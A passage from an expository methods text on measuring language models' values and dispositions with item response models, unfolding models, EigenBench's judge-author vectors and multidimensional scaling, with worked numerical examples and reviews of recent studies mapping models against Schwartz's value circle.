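Political scientists reach the two-parameter model from a theory of voting. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, set out the steps, following the model of Clinton, Jackman and Rivers. A vote offers two outcomes, one at the point ζ (zeta) if the bill passes and one at ψ (psi) if it fails. A legislator at θ likes an outcome less the further away it is, with the loss growing as the square of the distance:

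value of "yes" = −(θ − ζ)² + random error

value of "no" = −(θ − ψ)² + random error.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

2(ζ − ψ)θ + ψ² − ζ² + combined random error.

Both squares contain −θ², so that term cancels and what remains is a straight line in θ. The legislator votes yes when the total is above zero. If the combined error follows a logistic distribution with scale s, the probability of a yes is σ(a(θ − b)), with

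a = 2(ζ − ψ)/s and b = (ζ + ψ)/2.

Seo and colleagues assume normally distributed errors instead, which gives a curve of almost the same shape. With the "yes" outcome at 1, the "no" outcome at 0 and s = 1, we get a = 2 and b = 0.5, the same values as for the document in the first example.

The threshold is thus the midpoint between the two outcomes. Discrimination is high when the outcomes are far apart or voters make few errors, and it is negative when the "yes" outcome lies lower on the scale than the "no" outcome. Different outcomes can produce the same threshold and discrimination. Points at 2 and −1 with s = 3 also give a = 2 and b = 0.5, so we can't tell from the votes whether a bill was a small step that legislators judged carefully or a large one that they judged carelessly.

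The "no" outcome is normally current law for a bill, and whatever the user is left with after a refusal for a harmful request. Judging whether an essay is acceptable has no obvious second outcome, so the derivation doesn't apply. A respondent might instead judge the essay by its distance from their own position. With only one distance, the θ² term doesn't cancel, and the chance of acceptance rises and then falls along the scale.

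### What the answers can't fix

As in the Rasch model, adding the same number to every position and threshold changes no prediction. With discriminations in the formula, the predictions also stay the same if we multiply every position and threshold by ten and divide every discrimination by ten, or if we reverse the sign of all three. The answers therefore can't determine the scale's origin, unit or direction.

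Researchers usually set the scale's origin and unit by giving the positions a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions, a standard normal prior on the positions has roughly the same effect. The unit then depends on the sample. A gap of one unit among thirty similar assistants may be a much smaller difference in behavior than the same gap in a sample that also includes base models. Positions from two studies are comparable only if the studies share respondents or documents that link the scales.

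Seo and colleagues suggest fixing the direction of the scale by requiring the most conservative legislators to have positive positions. A study of surveillance could instead require the proposal on private messages to have a positive discrimination. A prior centered on zero doesn't fix the direction, because it makes both directions equally likely. With only that prior, two runs of the same software may settle on opposite directions, and averaging their results would push every position toward zero.

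With two or more dimensions, rotating the positions and discriminations together also leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Suppose the axes are tolerance of surveillance and concern for animals. After a 45-degree rotation, one axis combines the two attitudes and the other contrasts them. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) proves that its method recovers the documents' discriminations accurately, but only up to such a rotation.

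Chen and colleagues describe two remedies. A researcher who knows what each document is about can decide in advance which dimensions it relates to and set its other discriminations to zero. With a suitable pattern of zeros, only one rotation remains possible. A researcher without that knowledge can have a computer search for the rotation that brings as many discriminations as possible close to zero, so that each document depends mainly on one or two dimensions. This makes the axes easier to name, but it assumes that each document really does depend on so few dimensions, which seems doubtful for long bills that mix many subjects.

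Even on a fixed scale, Meisels, Huang and Tang (2026) argue in *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data*, an estimated political position mixes a general part with a part specific to the data source, and one source alone can't separate them. Their example is members of Congress, who vote only on what reaches the floor but can put almost anything in a campaign platform. Measures from different sources agree closely about who is a Democrat and who is a Republican, but only weakly about the order of members within each party. A position estimated from a language model's votes in the role of a legislator probably also mixes a general part with one specific to that source.

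### Finding the numbers

Estimation starts from the probability of the whole table. Item response models assume local independence, which means that once the positions and curves are known, one answer carries no further information about another. The probability of the table is then the product of the probabilities of its cells. Two nearly identical drafts of one bill violate this assumption, because a respondent will usually treat them alike for reasons unrelated to its position. As a result, the drafts' estimated discriminations tend to be too high.

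Joint maximum likelihood chooses all the positions and curves at once to make this product as large as possible. It is fast, but Chen and colleagues explain that when the number of documents is fixed, the estimated curves don't converge on the true ones however many respondents take part, because each new respondent adds another unknown position. This problem fades when the numbers of respondents and documents both grow. A different problem arises when all discriminations are positive and a respondent accepts every document. Moving that respondent upward always improves the fit, so its best position is infinite.

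Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the curves first and the respondents' positions afterward. To fit the curves, it treats the positions as draws from a population distribution, usually a normal one, and averages over all the positions each respondent could have. A common algorithm for this, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between using the current curves to calculate how probable each position is for each respondent and using those probabilities to improve the curves.

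The averaging takes much more computation with each added dimension. Wu and colleagues used a grid of 61 points for one dimension. A grid that fine would need 3,721 points for two dimensions and about 227,000 for three. Some newer versions of EM replace the grid with random draws. Thirty commercial assistants aren't a random sample from any population, so the normal distribution mainly keeps the estimates within reasonable bounds.

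Sampling methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, produce thousands of complete sets of positions and curves, with more plausible sets appearing more often. If a model's position varies between 0.2 and 1.4 across these sets, the researcher can see that its rank is uncertain. Variational inference instead uses optimization to choose a distribution from a family of simple ones, picking the closest to the distribution that sampling would draw from.

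On simulated answers to 100 questions by about 1.56 million people, sampling took 217 hours and Wu and colleagues' variational method took 800 seconds. The two were about equally accurate on large tables. But with only 100 people, the positions from the variational method had a correlation of 0.58 with the true ones, and the researchers had to train it ten times as long to reach 0.95. EM was the fastest method on small and medium tables but predicted missing answers much less accurately in every simulation.

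Tables of language models resemble the small case, often with a few dozen rows and hundreds of columns, so speed hardly matters and sampling looks safer. Hofmann and colleagues used sampling for their 102 models, with hierarchical priors, which estimate what a typical document looks like and pull the estimates for poorly measured documents toward it.

No algorithm makes up for having too few respondents. Thirty models judging 500 documents give 15,000 answers for 1,030 unknowns, but each document's curve is estimated from only thirty answers. If 27 models accept a document, the estimate of its discrimination depends largely on which three rejected it.

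### Documents that respondents reject from both sides

In November 2021, six progressive Democrats known as the Squad joined conservative Republicans in voting against an infrastructure bill, to protest what they saw as too weak a commitment to a larger package of social and climate spending. A curve that only rises or only falls can't represent opposition from both ends well, and tends to treat a "no" from the left as a sign of conservatism. NOMINATE, the standard map of Congress, places Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the Squad, to the right of 69 percent of Democrats in the House of 2019–2020.

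Seo and colleagues keep the ordinary curve but let individual votes depart from it. They add an extra number to the formula for every pair of legislator and bill, and a penalty that keeps nearly all of these numbers at zero. The few that aren't zero mark probable protest votes. In a simulated House with 1,455 votes, they reversed 80 votes for each of four legislators at the left end. The standard method misplaced those four by more than 0.6, and the new one by at most 0.2. In the real House of 2019–2020, the new method moved Ocasio-Cortez's estimated position from near the middle of the chamber to its most liberal 4 percent.

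This works if such votes are exceptions. The proof that the method gives a unique answer, apart from the direction of the scale, requires that more than half of the legislators and more than half of the bills have no such votes. When moderate documents are regularly rejected from both ends of the scale, it makes more sense to change the curve.

Unfolding models do that. In the simplest one, a document has a location δ (delta) and

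P(accept) = exp(−(θ − δ)²/2).

The table below compares this curve, with δ = 0.5, to the two-parameter curve from the first example.

| Position | Two-parameter model (a = 2, b = 0.5) | Unfolding model (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 0.98 | 0.14 |

If respondents lie evenly on both sides of a document like the one in the last column, acceptance neither rises nor falls overall along the scale. A two-parameter model would give the document a discrimination near zero, as if respondents had answered at random. Hofmann and colleagues found that many low-discrimination questions in ability tests had wrong answer keys, which is a good reason to remove such questions from a test. In a study of values, removing low-discrimination items could discard the moderate documents, which are best suited to separating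 the center from the extremes.

The problem depends on where the respondents in the sample lie. If they all lie below δ, their answers cover only the rising half of the curve, and the two-parameter model fits reasonably well. Adding respondents who lie above δ can then make a document's estimated discrimination fall sharply, even though nobody's opinion of it has changed.

Lei and Rodriguez (2026), in *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models*, examine the most popular model of this type, the generalized graded unfolding model. It allows respondents to disagree "from above" or "from below", but its curves are always symmetric and end in strong disagreement at both extremes, so the estimates depend on how statements are worded. For example, people at both ends of the immigration debate may strongly agree that undocumented immigration is an important issue that must be addressed,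 and strongly disagree that there are more important issues. The model can represent their responses to the second statement but not the first, unless the researcher reverses the coding beforehand.

Their alternative uses the spatial theory but adds a third point. For a yes-or-no question, the "yes" outcome can sit in the middle with a "no" outcome on either side, one for respondents who think a measure goes too far and one for those who think it doesn't go far enough. The two "no" points can be at different distances from the "yes" point, so the curve doesn't have to be symmetric. The model also estimates, for each question, whether agreement belongs in the middle or at the two ends. If one outer point is moved to infinity, the model reduces to the ordinary model of voting. On a survey of American attitudes to immigration, the new model fitted better than the older one after allowing for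 its complexity.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply a similar idea to language models. They study propensities, meaning tendencies such as risk aversion. More skill doesn't hurt on a test, but too much caution can be as damaging as too little. Each task therefore gets an ideal band from b₁ to b₂, and the formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one:

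P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

The factor A makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also increase a for narrow bands, to keep the probability near 0.5 at both limits. For a band from −3 to 1, with an initial a of 1, the formula gives a probability of 1 in the middle, 0.54 at the upper limit and 0.04 two units beyond it. If b₂ goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the two-parameter model remains.

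GPT-4.1 reads each task and assigns the band limits using a written rubric that runs from −3 to 3, so the bands aren't estimated from the answers. Because the limits are known, the method can place a single language model on the scale without comparing it to any other, which the Rasch model can't do when the thresholds are unknown. But the scale depends on how GPT-4.1 applies the rubric.

To test the method, the researchers told twelve models to adopt attitudes to risk ranging from strong aversion to strong attraction, and did the same for three other propensities. For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimated position correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more. For one small Qwen 3 model, the correlation was only 0.41 for risk and 0.30 for introversion. The estimates used maximum likelihood with no prior, and one diverged. When OpenAI's o1 was given the strongest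 instruction to be prudent about answering, its estimated position was −13.68, with an uncertainty of ±393.

In this experiment, "success" meant choosing the right option in a multiple-choice task. The mathematics stays the same if "success" means accepting a document, but the rubric would then have to describe which respondents should find a document acceptable, and a mistake in the rubric would shift every position.

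Distances can also supplement an ordinary item response model. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives each language model an overall performance level and each benchmark question an overall easiness, then places models and questions in a shared space. A model is more likely to answer a question correctly when the two lie close together, so two models with the same overall level can do well on different questions. If the model were fitted to accept and reject verdicts instead, the overall level might capture how readily each language model accepts documents in general, and the distances might show which documents it is especially likely to accept.

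### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Some systems reveal the probability a model assigns to each answer, and researchers can fit the curve directly to those probabilities. On the document with a = 2 and b = 0.5, language models that accept with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 have positions of 0.60 and 1.97. Recording both acceptances as 1 would hide this large gap.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, do this with a fractional-response model. For an ordinary verdict y, which is 0 or 1, the contribution of one cell to the log-likelihood is

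y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P).

They keep the expression but let y be any number from 0 to 1. The result is no longer a true likelihood, because a fraction can't be the outcome of a coin toss. The method still works in large samples if the curve gives the right average answer, whatever the distribution around it. A model that accepts a document in 24 of 30 repeated conversations contributes 24 acceptances and 6 rejections, but still counts as one respondent.

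Some commercial models don't provide probabilities, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to read in advance. Takayama and Shimizu therefore combine probabilities with accept or reject verdicts, and assign a single position to any model that supplies both. In their simulations, adding respondents with probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding respondents with verdicts. Adding noisy verdicts to already precise probabilities could increase the error when every observation had equal weight.

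The two formats can be combined only if the probability and the verdict have the same average. A model's immediate inclination to accept may differ from its decision after a page of reasoning, and the two may come from different prompts. When Takayama and Shimizu merged probabilities and verdicts from two public collections of MMLU results, they found that ability shifted systematically between the two testing procedures. A preference for the first option or for the word "yes" affects probabilities too, so researchers still have to balance the order and wording.

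### EigenBench: judges and judged in one space

In the models above, respondents judge documents supplied by others. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has language models judge one another's writing, so each model is both a judge and an author. Two models reply to a scenario, such as a question from Reddit. A third model receives both replies, without their authors' names, and a "constitution", a list of principles on a theme such as kindness. It comments on each reply and then picks the better one or declares a tie. The models that wrote the replies never see the constitution. Each judge compares the replies in both orders, and contradictory choices count as a tie.

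Every model gets two vectors. Its judge lens, u, describes what it pays attention to when judging, and its disposition, v, describes how its own replies come across. When judge i compares authors j and k, the chances of a win for j, a win for k and a tie are proportional to

exp(uᵢ·vⱼ), exp(uᵢ·vₖ) and λᵢ exp(½uᵢ·(vⱼ + vₖ)),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and λ is the judge's tendency to declare ties. Suppose two authors have dispositions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A judge with lens (1, 0.5) and λ = 1.2 prefers the first with probability 0.39, prefers the second with probability 0.24 and calls a tie with probability 0.37. A judge with lens (0.2, 1) would favor the second author.

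Apart from ties, this is the multidimensional item response model again. The log-odds of preferring j to k are uᵢ·(vⱼ − vₖ), so the lens acts as the judge's position and the difference between the two authors' vectors acts as the discriminations. There is no intercept, because neither author has an advantage independent of the judge's lens. The coordinates can rotate here too, and Chang and colleagues claim uniqueness only for the table of trust scores they calculate from the fitted vectors.

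They combine those scores into a ranking by giving more weight to judges that rank highly themselves, because they assume that a kinder model is a better judge of kindness. They concede that this may not hold for traits such as plain speaking. For inferring values, the lenses are more useful than the ranking, which averages over the disagreements between judges. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged kindness while playing twenty historical figures. The lenses ran roughly from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to Pope Francis, which suggests that the same model read the same principles differently depending on its role.

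When five language models each played five roles, including a Taoist and a corporate one, the role explained 79 percent of the variation in scores and the underlying model explained 21 percent.

Chang and colleagues checked their method in two ways. Human judges differed from the language models about as much as they differed from one another. On difficult science questions, the method ranked 15 models without access to the correct answers, and its ranking correlated with their actual order at 0.77 (Kendall's tau). Both checks concern how models rate and rank one another, so they provide little support for reading the lenses as values. The evidence for a small number of dimensions is somewhat better. The error on held-out comparisons was often lowest with as many dimensions as models, but two dimensions did almost as well.

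## Multidimensional scaling: from agreement to a map

Multidimensional scaling starts from how often each pair of respondents agrees and arranges the respondents as points, placing those who often agree close together. Unlike an item response model, it doesn't need an assumption about how a respondent's position affects each verdict.

### From agreement to distance

Suppose models A, B and C judge ten documents. A and B agree on 8, B and C on 7, and A and C on 5. The simplest distance between two models is the share of documents on which they disagree, which gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Because 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, the models fit exactly on a line, with A at 0, B at 0.2 and C at 0.5. B agrees with either A or C on each of the five documents where those two disagree, and all three models agree on the other five.

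If A and C instead agree on 7 documents, their distance is 0.3. On a line, the longest distance equals the sum of the other two, but 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 don't fit that rule. They form a triangle, which needs a second dimension. A now disagrees with both other models on one document, B on one and C on two, so no model lies between the other two.

With only ten documents, this change could easily be chance. If two models disagree on 20 percent of all documents of some kind, the disagreement rate in a sample of ten has a standard error of 0.13. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, prove a bound for the case where every vote splits the respondents at a random point on a line. For 30 models, the bound implies that about 460 documents are enough to estimate all 435 pairwise distances to within 0.1, with at least 90 percent probability.

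The share of disagreements also makes permissive models look alike. Two unrelated models that each accept 90 percent of documents will agree on about 82 percent of them. But the correlation r between their verdicts would be about zero, whatever their acceptance rates. The formula √(2(1 − r)) converts r into a distance, which is 0 for r = 1, 1.41 for r = 0 and 2 for r = −1.

### From distances to coordinates

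Classical scaling finds the coordinates with algebra. If x_A and x_C are the positions of two models, then

d² = x_A² + x_C² − 2x_A·x_C.

Double centering removes the first two terms. From each squared distance, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, add the mean of the whole table, and multiply by −½. What remains is the product of the two positions, measured from the center of the map. For A and C in the first example, this gives

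−½(0.25 − 0.0967 − 0.1133 + 0.0844) = −0.0622,

which is A's position, −0.233, times C's position, 0.267.

The next step splits the table of products into axes. Each axis has an eigenvector, which gives the models' relative positions along it, and an eigenvalue, which is the sum of the models' squared coordinates on that axis. Multiplying the eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue gives the coordinates. In the first example, the only eigenvalue above zero is 0.127, so one axis reproduces every distance. The triangle has eigenvalues of 0.053 and 0.020, so the second axis accounts for 27 percent of the total. To draw a map, researchers keep the few axes with the largest eigenvalues.

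Some eigenvalues can be negative, in which case no map reproduces the distances exactly, however many dimensions it has. Suppose A, B, C and D judge two documents. A accepts neither, B only the first, C both and D only the second. A and C disagree on both documents, so they are 1 apart, and B is 0.5 from each. B therefore has to lie halfway between them, and so does D. That puts B and D at the same point, but they also disagree on both documents and should be 1 apart.

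Another approach is to have a computer move the points around until the misfit is as small as possible. The usual measure of misfit is stress:

stress = √( Σ(map distance − original distance)² / Σ(original distance)² ).

If we force the triangle onto a line, the best arrangement has distances of 0.13, 0.23 and 0.37 instead of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and its stress is 0.25. In two dimensions the stress is zero. Ordinal scaling is a looser version that tries to preserve only the order of the distances, so that the most similar pair ends up closest.

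*Partition Decomposition for Roll Call Data* (2011) adds dimensions until stress drops below 0.1. One of its maps of votes in Congress reached 0.043 with two dimensions, while another part of the analysis needed three to reach 0.078. A fixed cutoff is only a rough guide, because a few points are easier to fit than many. *Multidimensional Scaling*, an R package by Mair, De Leeuw and colleagues, provides more direct checks, including redrawing the map with one point left out, redrawing it from resampled data, and comparing its stress with the stress of shuffled data.

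### How one ordering can look like two dimensions

Diaconis and colleagues applied classical scaling to 669 votes cast in 2005 by 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They reasoned that small distances are more trustworthy than large ones, so they compressed the large ones by replacing each distance d with 1 − e^(−d). For A, B and C on their line, the distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.18, 0.26 and 0.39. The first two now add up to more than the third, so the line has to bend at B. With hundreds of respondents, the result is a curve known as a horseshoe.

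The House data produced two horseshoes, one for each party. The first three eigenvalues were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. According to the paper's theory, the first axis separates the parties, and the other two mostly show how the members of each party are ordered from left to right. A researcher could mistake those two axes for further political issues.

Principal component analysis, which many studies apply directly to the table of verdicts, has the same problem. When answers are coded 0 and 1, it in effect uses the square root of the share of disagreements as the distance. A, B and C then form a right-angled triangle, although their verdicts fit a single line perfectly. A curved band of points is therefore a reason to check whether one ordering along the curve explains the verdicts just as well.

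### Comparing two maps

Shifting, rotating or mirroring a map leaves all its distances unchanged. Two maps can therefore look different even though they contain the same information. Procrustes alignment removes these differences by centering both maps and finding the rotation or reflection R that minimizes

‖XR − Y‖²,

the sum of squared gaps between matching points. Researchers often also scale both maps to the same size. If the squared coordinates of each map add up to 1 and the alignment may stretch or shrink one of them, the remaining misfit runs from 0 for identical shapes to 1.

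Because the alignment uses the rotation that fits best, even unrelated maps show some resemblance. Two random maps of 19 points on a plane would have an average misfit of about 0.92.

### Schwartz's circle and its negative correlations

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with values that serve compatible motives near each other and those that serve conflicting motives on opposite sides. Self-direction, the wish to think and choose for oneself, lies near stimulation and across from conformity. Two broad contrasts organize the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and concern for one's own success and power versus concern for others.

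The theory describes which values the same person ranks high together, so the map starts from correlations across people. On an ideal circle, the correlation r between two values is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is near 1 for neighbors, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. The formula √(2(1 − r)) then gives the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. Without negative correlations, the map would show conflicting values, such as conformity and self-direction, as if they were unrelated.

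Raw answers often hide these conflicts. Some people rate every value as important, which makes all the values correlate positively, just as a model that tends to accept makes documents look alike. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating before computing correlations. This subtraction itself makes some correlations negative. With 19 equally variable values, the correlations must average about −0.06, so the pattern around the circle is better evidence of conflict than the minus signs alone. In *Value Faces* (2026), a study of the values people show in conversations, correlations fell steadily with distance on the circle, from 0.26 for neighbors to −0.17 for opposites.

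### Do models' answers form the circle?

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Each item describes a person, and the model rates how similar that person is to itself on a scale from 1 to 6. Every model answered 300 times under each of five prompts, at two temperatures. The researchers correlated the 19 value scores across the 300 runs, used the correlations to map the values, and aligned that map with one based on data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

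| Prompt | What it adds to the instructions | Misfit with the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Names | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Persona | A short character sketch written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | One thing the person cares about, such as protecting nature | 0.10–0.23 |

The ranges cover all models and temperatures that gave usable results. If the researchers scaled their maps to a total size of 1, the 0.92 for GPT-4 under the basic prompt is about what unrelated maps would produce. Under that prompt, the 300 runs are repetitions by one model, so they either barely differed or differed inconsistently. Many combinations of model and prompt still ranked the values in nearly the human order on average, so a model can match the average person's priorities without reproducing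 how people differ from one another.

The value anchor supplies those differences. Telling a model to answer as someone who cares about one value raised its ratings of neighboring values and lowered those of opposite ones. Averaged over all the anchors, the ratings roughly followed a sine wave around the circle. This shape is enough to produce the human pattern. If a persona anchored at angle α scores a value at angle φ as cos(φ − α), and the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, then the correlation between any two values is exactly the cosine of the angle between them.

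Rozen and colleagues conclude that models shouldn't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of priorities, though suitable prompts can get them to produce a population of coherent characters. The circle in the value-anchor condition is good evidence that the models had learned which values people tend to hold together, but weak evidence about the models' own priorities, because the researchers chose the 19 anchors and so decided how the respondents would differ.

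### Ranking statements against one another

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used newer models and a format that makes it impossible to rate everything as important. They asked 35 people to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with room for only eight in the top column and eight in the bottom. Twelve models ranked the same statements from first to last, ten times at each of two temperatures, and a fixed rule used each of the 240 rankings to place the statements in the same columns.

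Zheng and colleagues found three typical viewpoints in the human sorts, which they named Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty and Accountability. Each statement's place in these viewpoints gave its coordinates on the human map. The researchers made a separate map for each model at each temperature, using the main patterns of variation across its ten rankings.

The model maps bore little resemblance to the human one. After Procrustes alignment, the highest correlation between model and human coordinates was 0.372, for GPT-5.1. For the distances between statements, which can be compared without alignment, the highest correlation was 0.176, for DeepSeek-V3.

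These low scores are weaker evidence about the models' values than they seem. A map made from ten runs of one model under one prompt shows how its answers vary at random, while the human map shows how 35 people differ, so even a model with very human priorities might score poorly. No map can be made for a model that answers identically in every run, which happened in five of the 24 conditions, including both temperatures for two Qwen models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same answers each time, with an average correlation of 0.997 between runs at temperature zero, and its map scored only 0.065.

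Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the human viewpoints, which avoids this problem. The best correlation with any viewpoint had a median of 0.143 and never exceeded 0.332. But GPT-5.1's average rankings under different prompt wordings correlated at only 0.099 at temperature zero and 0.302 at the higher temperature, based on three runs per prompt. At least for that model, a single ranking of 140 statements seems too dependent on the prompt's wording to reveal a stable order of priorities.

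### A circle without any answers

A map of values doesn't require respondents. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert and colleagues converted the text of Schwartz's 57 items into embeddings, without having a model rate the items. They used each item's embedding in place of its column of ratings, treating each number as one person's answer.

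Raw embeddings rarely produce negative correlations, because all the items share features of ordinary questionnaire language. The researchers therefore subtracted the average of the 57 embeddings from each one. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Mathematically, this is the same correction as subtracting each person's average rating.

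The best embedding model produced correlations between values that correlated at 0.74 with the human ones, accounting for 55 percent of their variation. Its map had the expected circular shape. After alignment with the human map, the two axes had similarity scores of 0.88 and 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. That corresponds to a misfit of roughly 0.3 on the scale used in the table above, if both studies scaled their maps the same way. If so, the text of the questions alone reproduced the human circle better than any of the six models' answers did under the basic prompt.

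The questionnaire is available online, so the embedding model may have seen it, or descriptions of Schwartz's theory, during training. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much. Either way, if a map of a model's judgments arranges the texts sensibly, the arrangement may come from the texts' meaning rather than the model's preferences. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also reports a similar circle among directions in a model's internal activity.

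A study that maps documents from accept and reject judgments needs a control map made only from embeddings of the same documents. If the two maps are very similar, the shape of the judgment map is little evidence of values. The most informative documents are those whose positions differ between the maps. A proposal to install station cameras and a proposal to remove them use nearly the same words, so their embeddings will probably be close together. If models that accept one tend to reject the other, the judgment map will separate them.

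Removing everything that the embeddings can predict would also remove some evidence of values, because someone who values privacy will treat documents about privacy alike. The control matters less for a map of the models. They all judged the same texts, so similar wording alone can't explain why one model accepts the privacy documents and another rejects them.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mapped respondents instead of texts. It placed 106 models and about 95,000 participants in the World Values Survey in a space with ten Schwartz values as its dimensions, then used UMAP to draw that space on a plane. Most models formed tight clusters at the edge of the human population. UMAP mainly preserves which points are neighbors, so the width of a gap on the drawing is a poor measure of how much two groups differ. Distances in the original ten dimensions, measured by comparing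 whole distributions of answers, are better evidence. By that measure, most models were further from even the closest country than the two most different countries were from each other.

### Adding distances to a Rasch model

Jeon, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions*, introduced the latent space item response model, the combination of a Rasch model and a shared map that the previous section mentioned. For verdicts, the formula is

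log-odds of acceptance = θ − b − γ × (distance between respondent and document).

The weight γ (gamma) can't be negative. If it is zero, the formula reduces to the Rasch model. Suppose γ is 1 and two AI models have the same position θ, one unit above a document's threshold. If the first is at a distance of 0.5 from the document and the second at a distance of 2, the first accepts it with a probability of 62 percent and the second with a probability of 27 percent.

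In an example by Jeon and colleagues, two students solve only the three algebra problems on a test and two solve only the three geometry problems. The Rasch model gives all four the same ability. In simulated data with 100 such students, the map put the two groups on opposite sides, each near the problems it had solved. When 20 of the 100 answered at random instead, the map put those 20 in the middle.

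The multidimensional item response model could also separate these groups, but it multiplies coordinates instead of measuring distances. Jeon and colleagues find distances easier to interpret. When coordinates are multiplied, two points in perpendicular directions from the center add nothing to the log-odds, whether they are 0.01 or 141 units apart.

They also applied the model to the answers of 642 people in a British survey who said whether abortion should be legal in seven situations. The data favored the model with distances, with a probability of 0.99. The map also isolated nine people with an unusual pattern of answers. Most of them would allow abortion when the woman simply doesn't want the child, but not after rape or when pregnancy seriously endangers her health. Some of them may have misread the questions. A map of language models could reveal unusual rows of judgments in the same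 way, and the researcher would then need to find out whether they reflect an unusual value or a faulty prompt.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* shows that a response habit can shape such a map. Luo and colleagues fitted LSIRM to correct and incorrect answers from 1,348 language models on 5,761 benchmark questions. Among 250 navigation questions, the map separated the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes" from the 145 whose correct answer was "No". On a set of logic puzzles, one model got all 122 "Yes" questions right and all 128 "No" questions wrong, while another did the reverse.

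The researchers then gave each model its own adjustment for every type of correct answer. This reduced the grouping of yes-or-no questions from 0.96 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means that neighboring questions always share the same answer. The grouping fell to 0.11 when the adjustments could also differ between tasks. In a separate analysis of 100 models, which already included such adjustments, adding the map still reduced held-out log-loss from 0.354 to 0.332, so a habit of answering yes or no did not explain all of the map's pattern. In a study of values, proposals to expand surveillance and proposals to reduce it could separate on the map because of a similar habit of accepting or rejecting.

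### What scaling and item response models give and lose

Multidimensional scaling needs only a table of distances, so it works with correlations, embeddings and rankings as well as verdicts. It doesn't assume a shape for the response curve, which makes it useful for a first look at data when nobody knows whether acceptance rises steadily along a dimension or peaks in the middle.

A distance between two models no longer shows which documents they disagreed on. If they disagree on 30 percent of documents, the map looks the same whether those documents are all about policing or spread over every subject. An ordinary scaling map also gives no probability that a model will accept a particular document, so it can't be scored by held-out log-loss without adding a statistical model that predicts those probabilities. Uncertainty in the points' positions has to be estimated by resampling.

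Item response models and the related NOMINATE maps of legislators keep the link to individual documents and can predict missing verdicts. But they can miss differences that their curves don't allow for. In 2005, the Republicans Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal side on 3 of 20 votes selected by a liberal advocacy group, but never on the same vote. A Rasch model fitted to those votes would give them the same position, even though they disagreed on six of the 20. Diaconis and colleagues' scaling of the full voting record placed them far apart, at ranks 248 and 373.

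The latent space model keeps both the document thresholds and these differences, but it has more parameters to estimate. For 30 models and 500 documents, it has about 1,590 unknowns with a two-dimensional map, compared with 1,030 for the two-parameter model. For a table of that size, it seems safer to fit a simple item response model first, then use a scaling map to look for groups of models that the simple model treats as identical.

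## Testing the fit and counting the dimensions

An item response program gives every respondent a position even if no single scale explains the judgments, and some common checks can't detect this. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a one-dimensional two-parameter model to each of six safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of requests or questions for testing AI models. The estimated positions ranked the AI models almost exactly as their raw scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, and the predicted pass rates for items had a typical error of at most 0.04. Neither result is much evidence that one dimension is enough, because each item has its own threshold, which lets the program match each pass rate separately, and because a respondent who passes more items nearly always gets a higher position.

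Suppose a quarter of the respondents accept every surveillance proposal, a quarter accept none, a quarter accept only those on cameras, and a quarter accept only those on private messages. A single scale can reproduce each proposal's 50 percent acceptance rate, but it can't predict all four groups' verdicts on both kinds of proposal. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait.

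### Comparing models on the same answers

Adding parameters to a statistical model can't worsen its best possible fit to the answers used for fitting, so researchers need to know whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. A likelihood-ratio test takes the gain in log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole table, and doubles it. If the extra parameters are useless, the doubled gain averages about one per parameter. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) instead charge a fixed price for each parameter:

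AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L,

where k is the number of parameters, L is the highest likelihood the model reaches and n is the number of observations. Lower is better for both.

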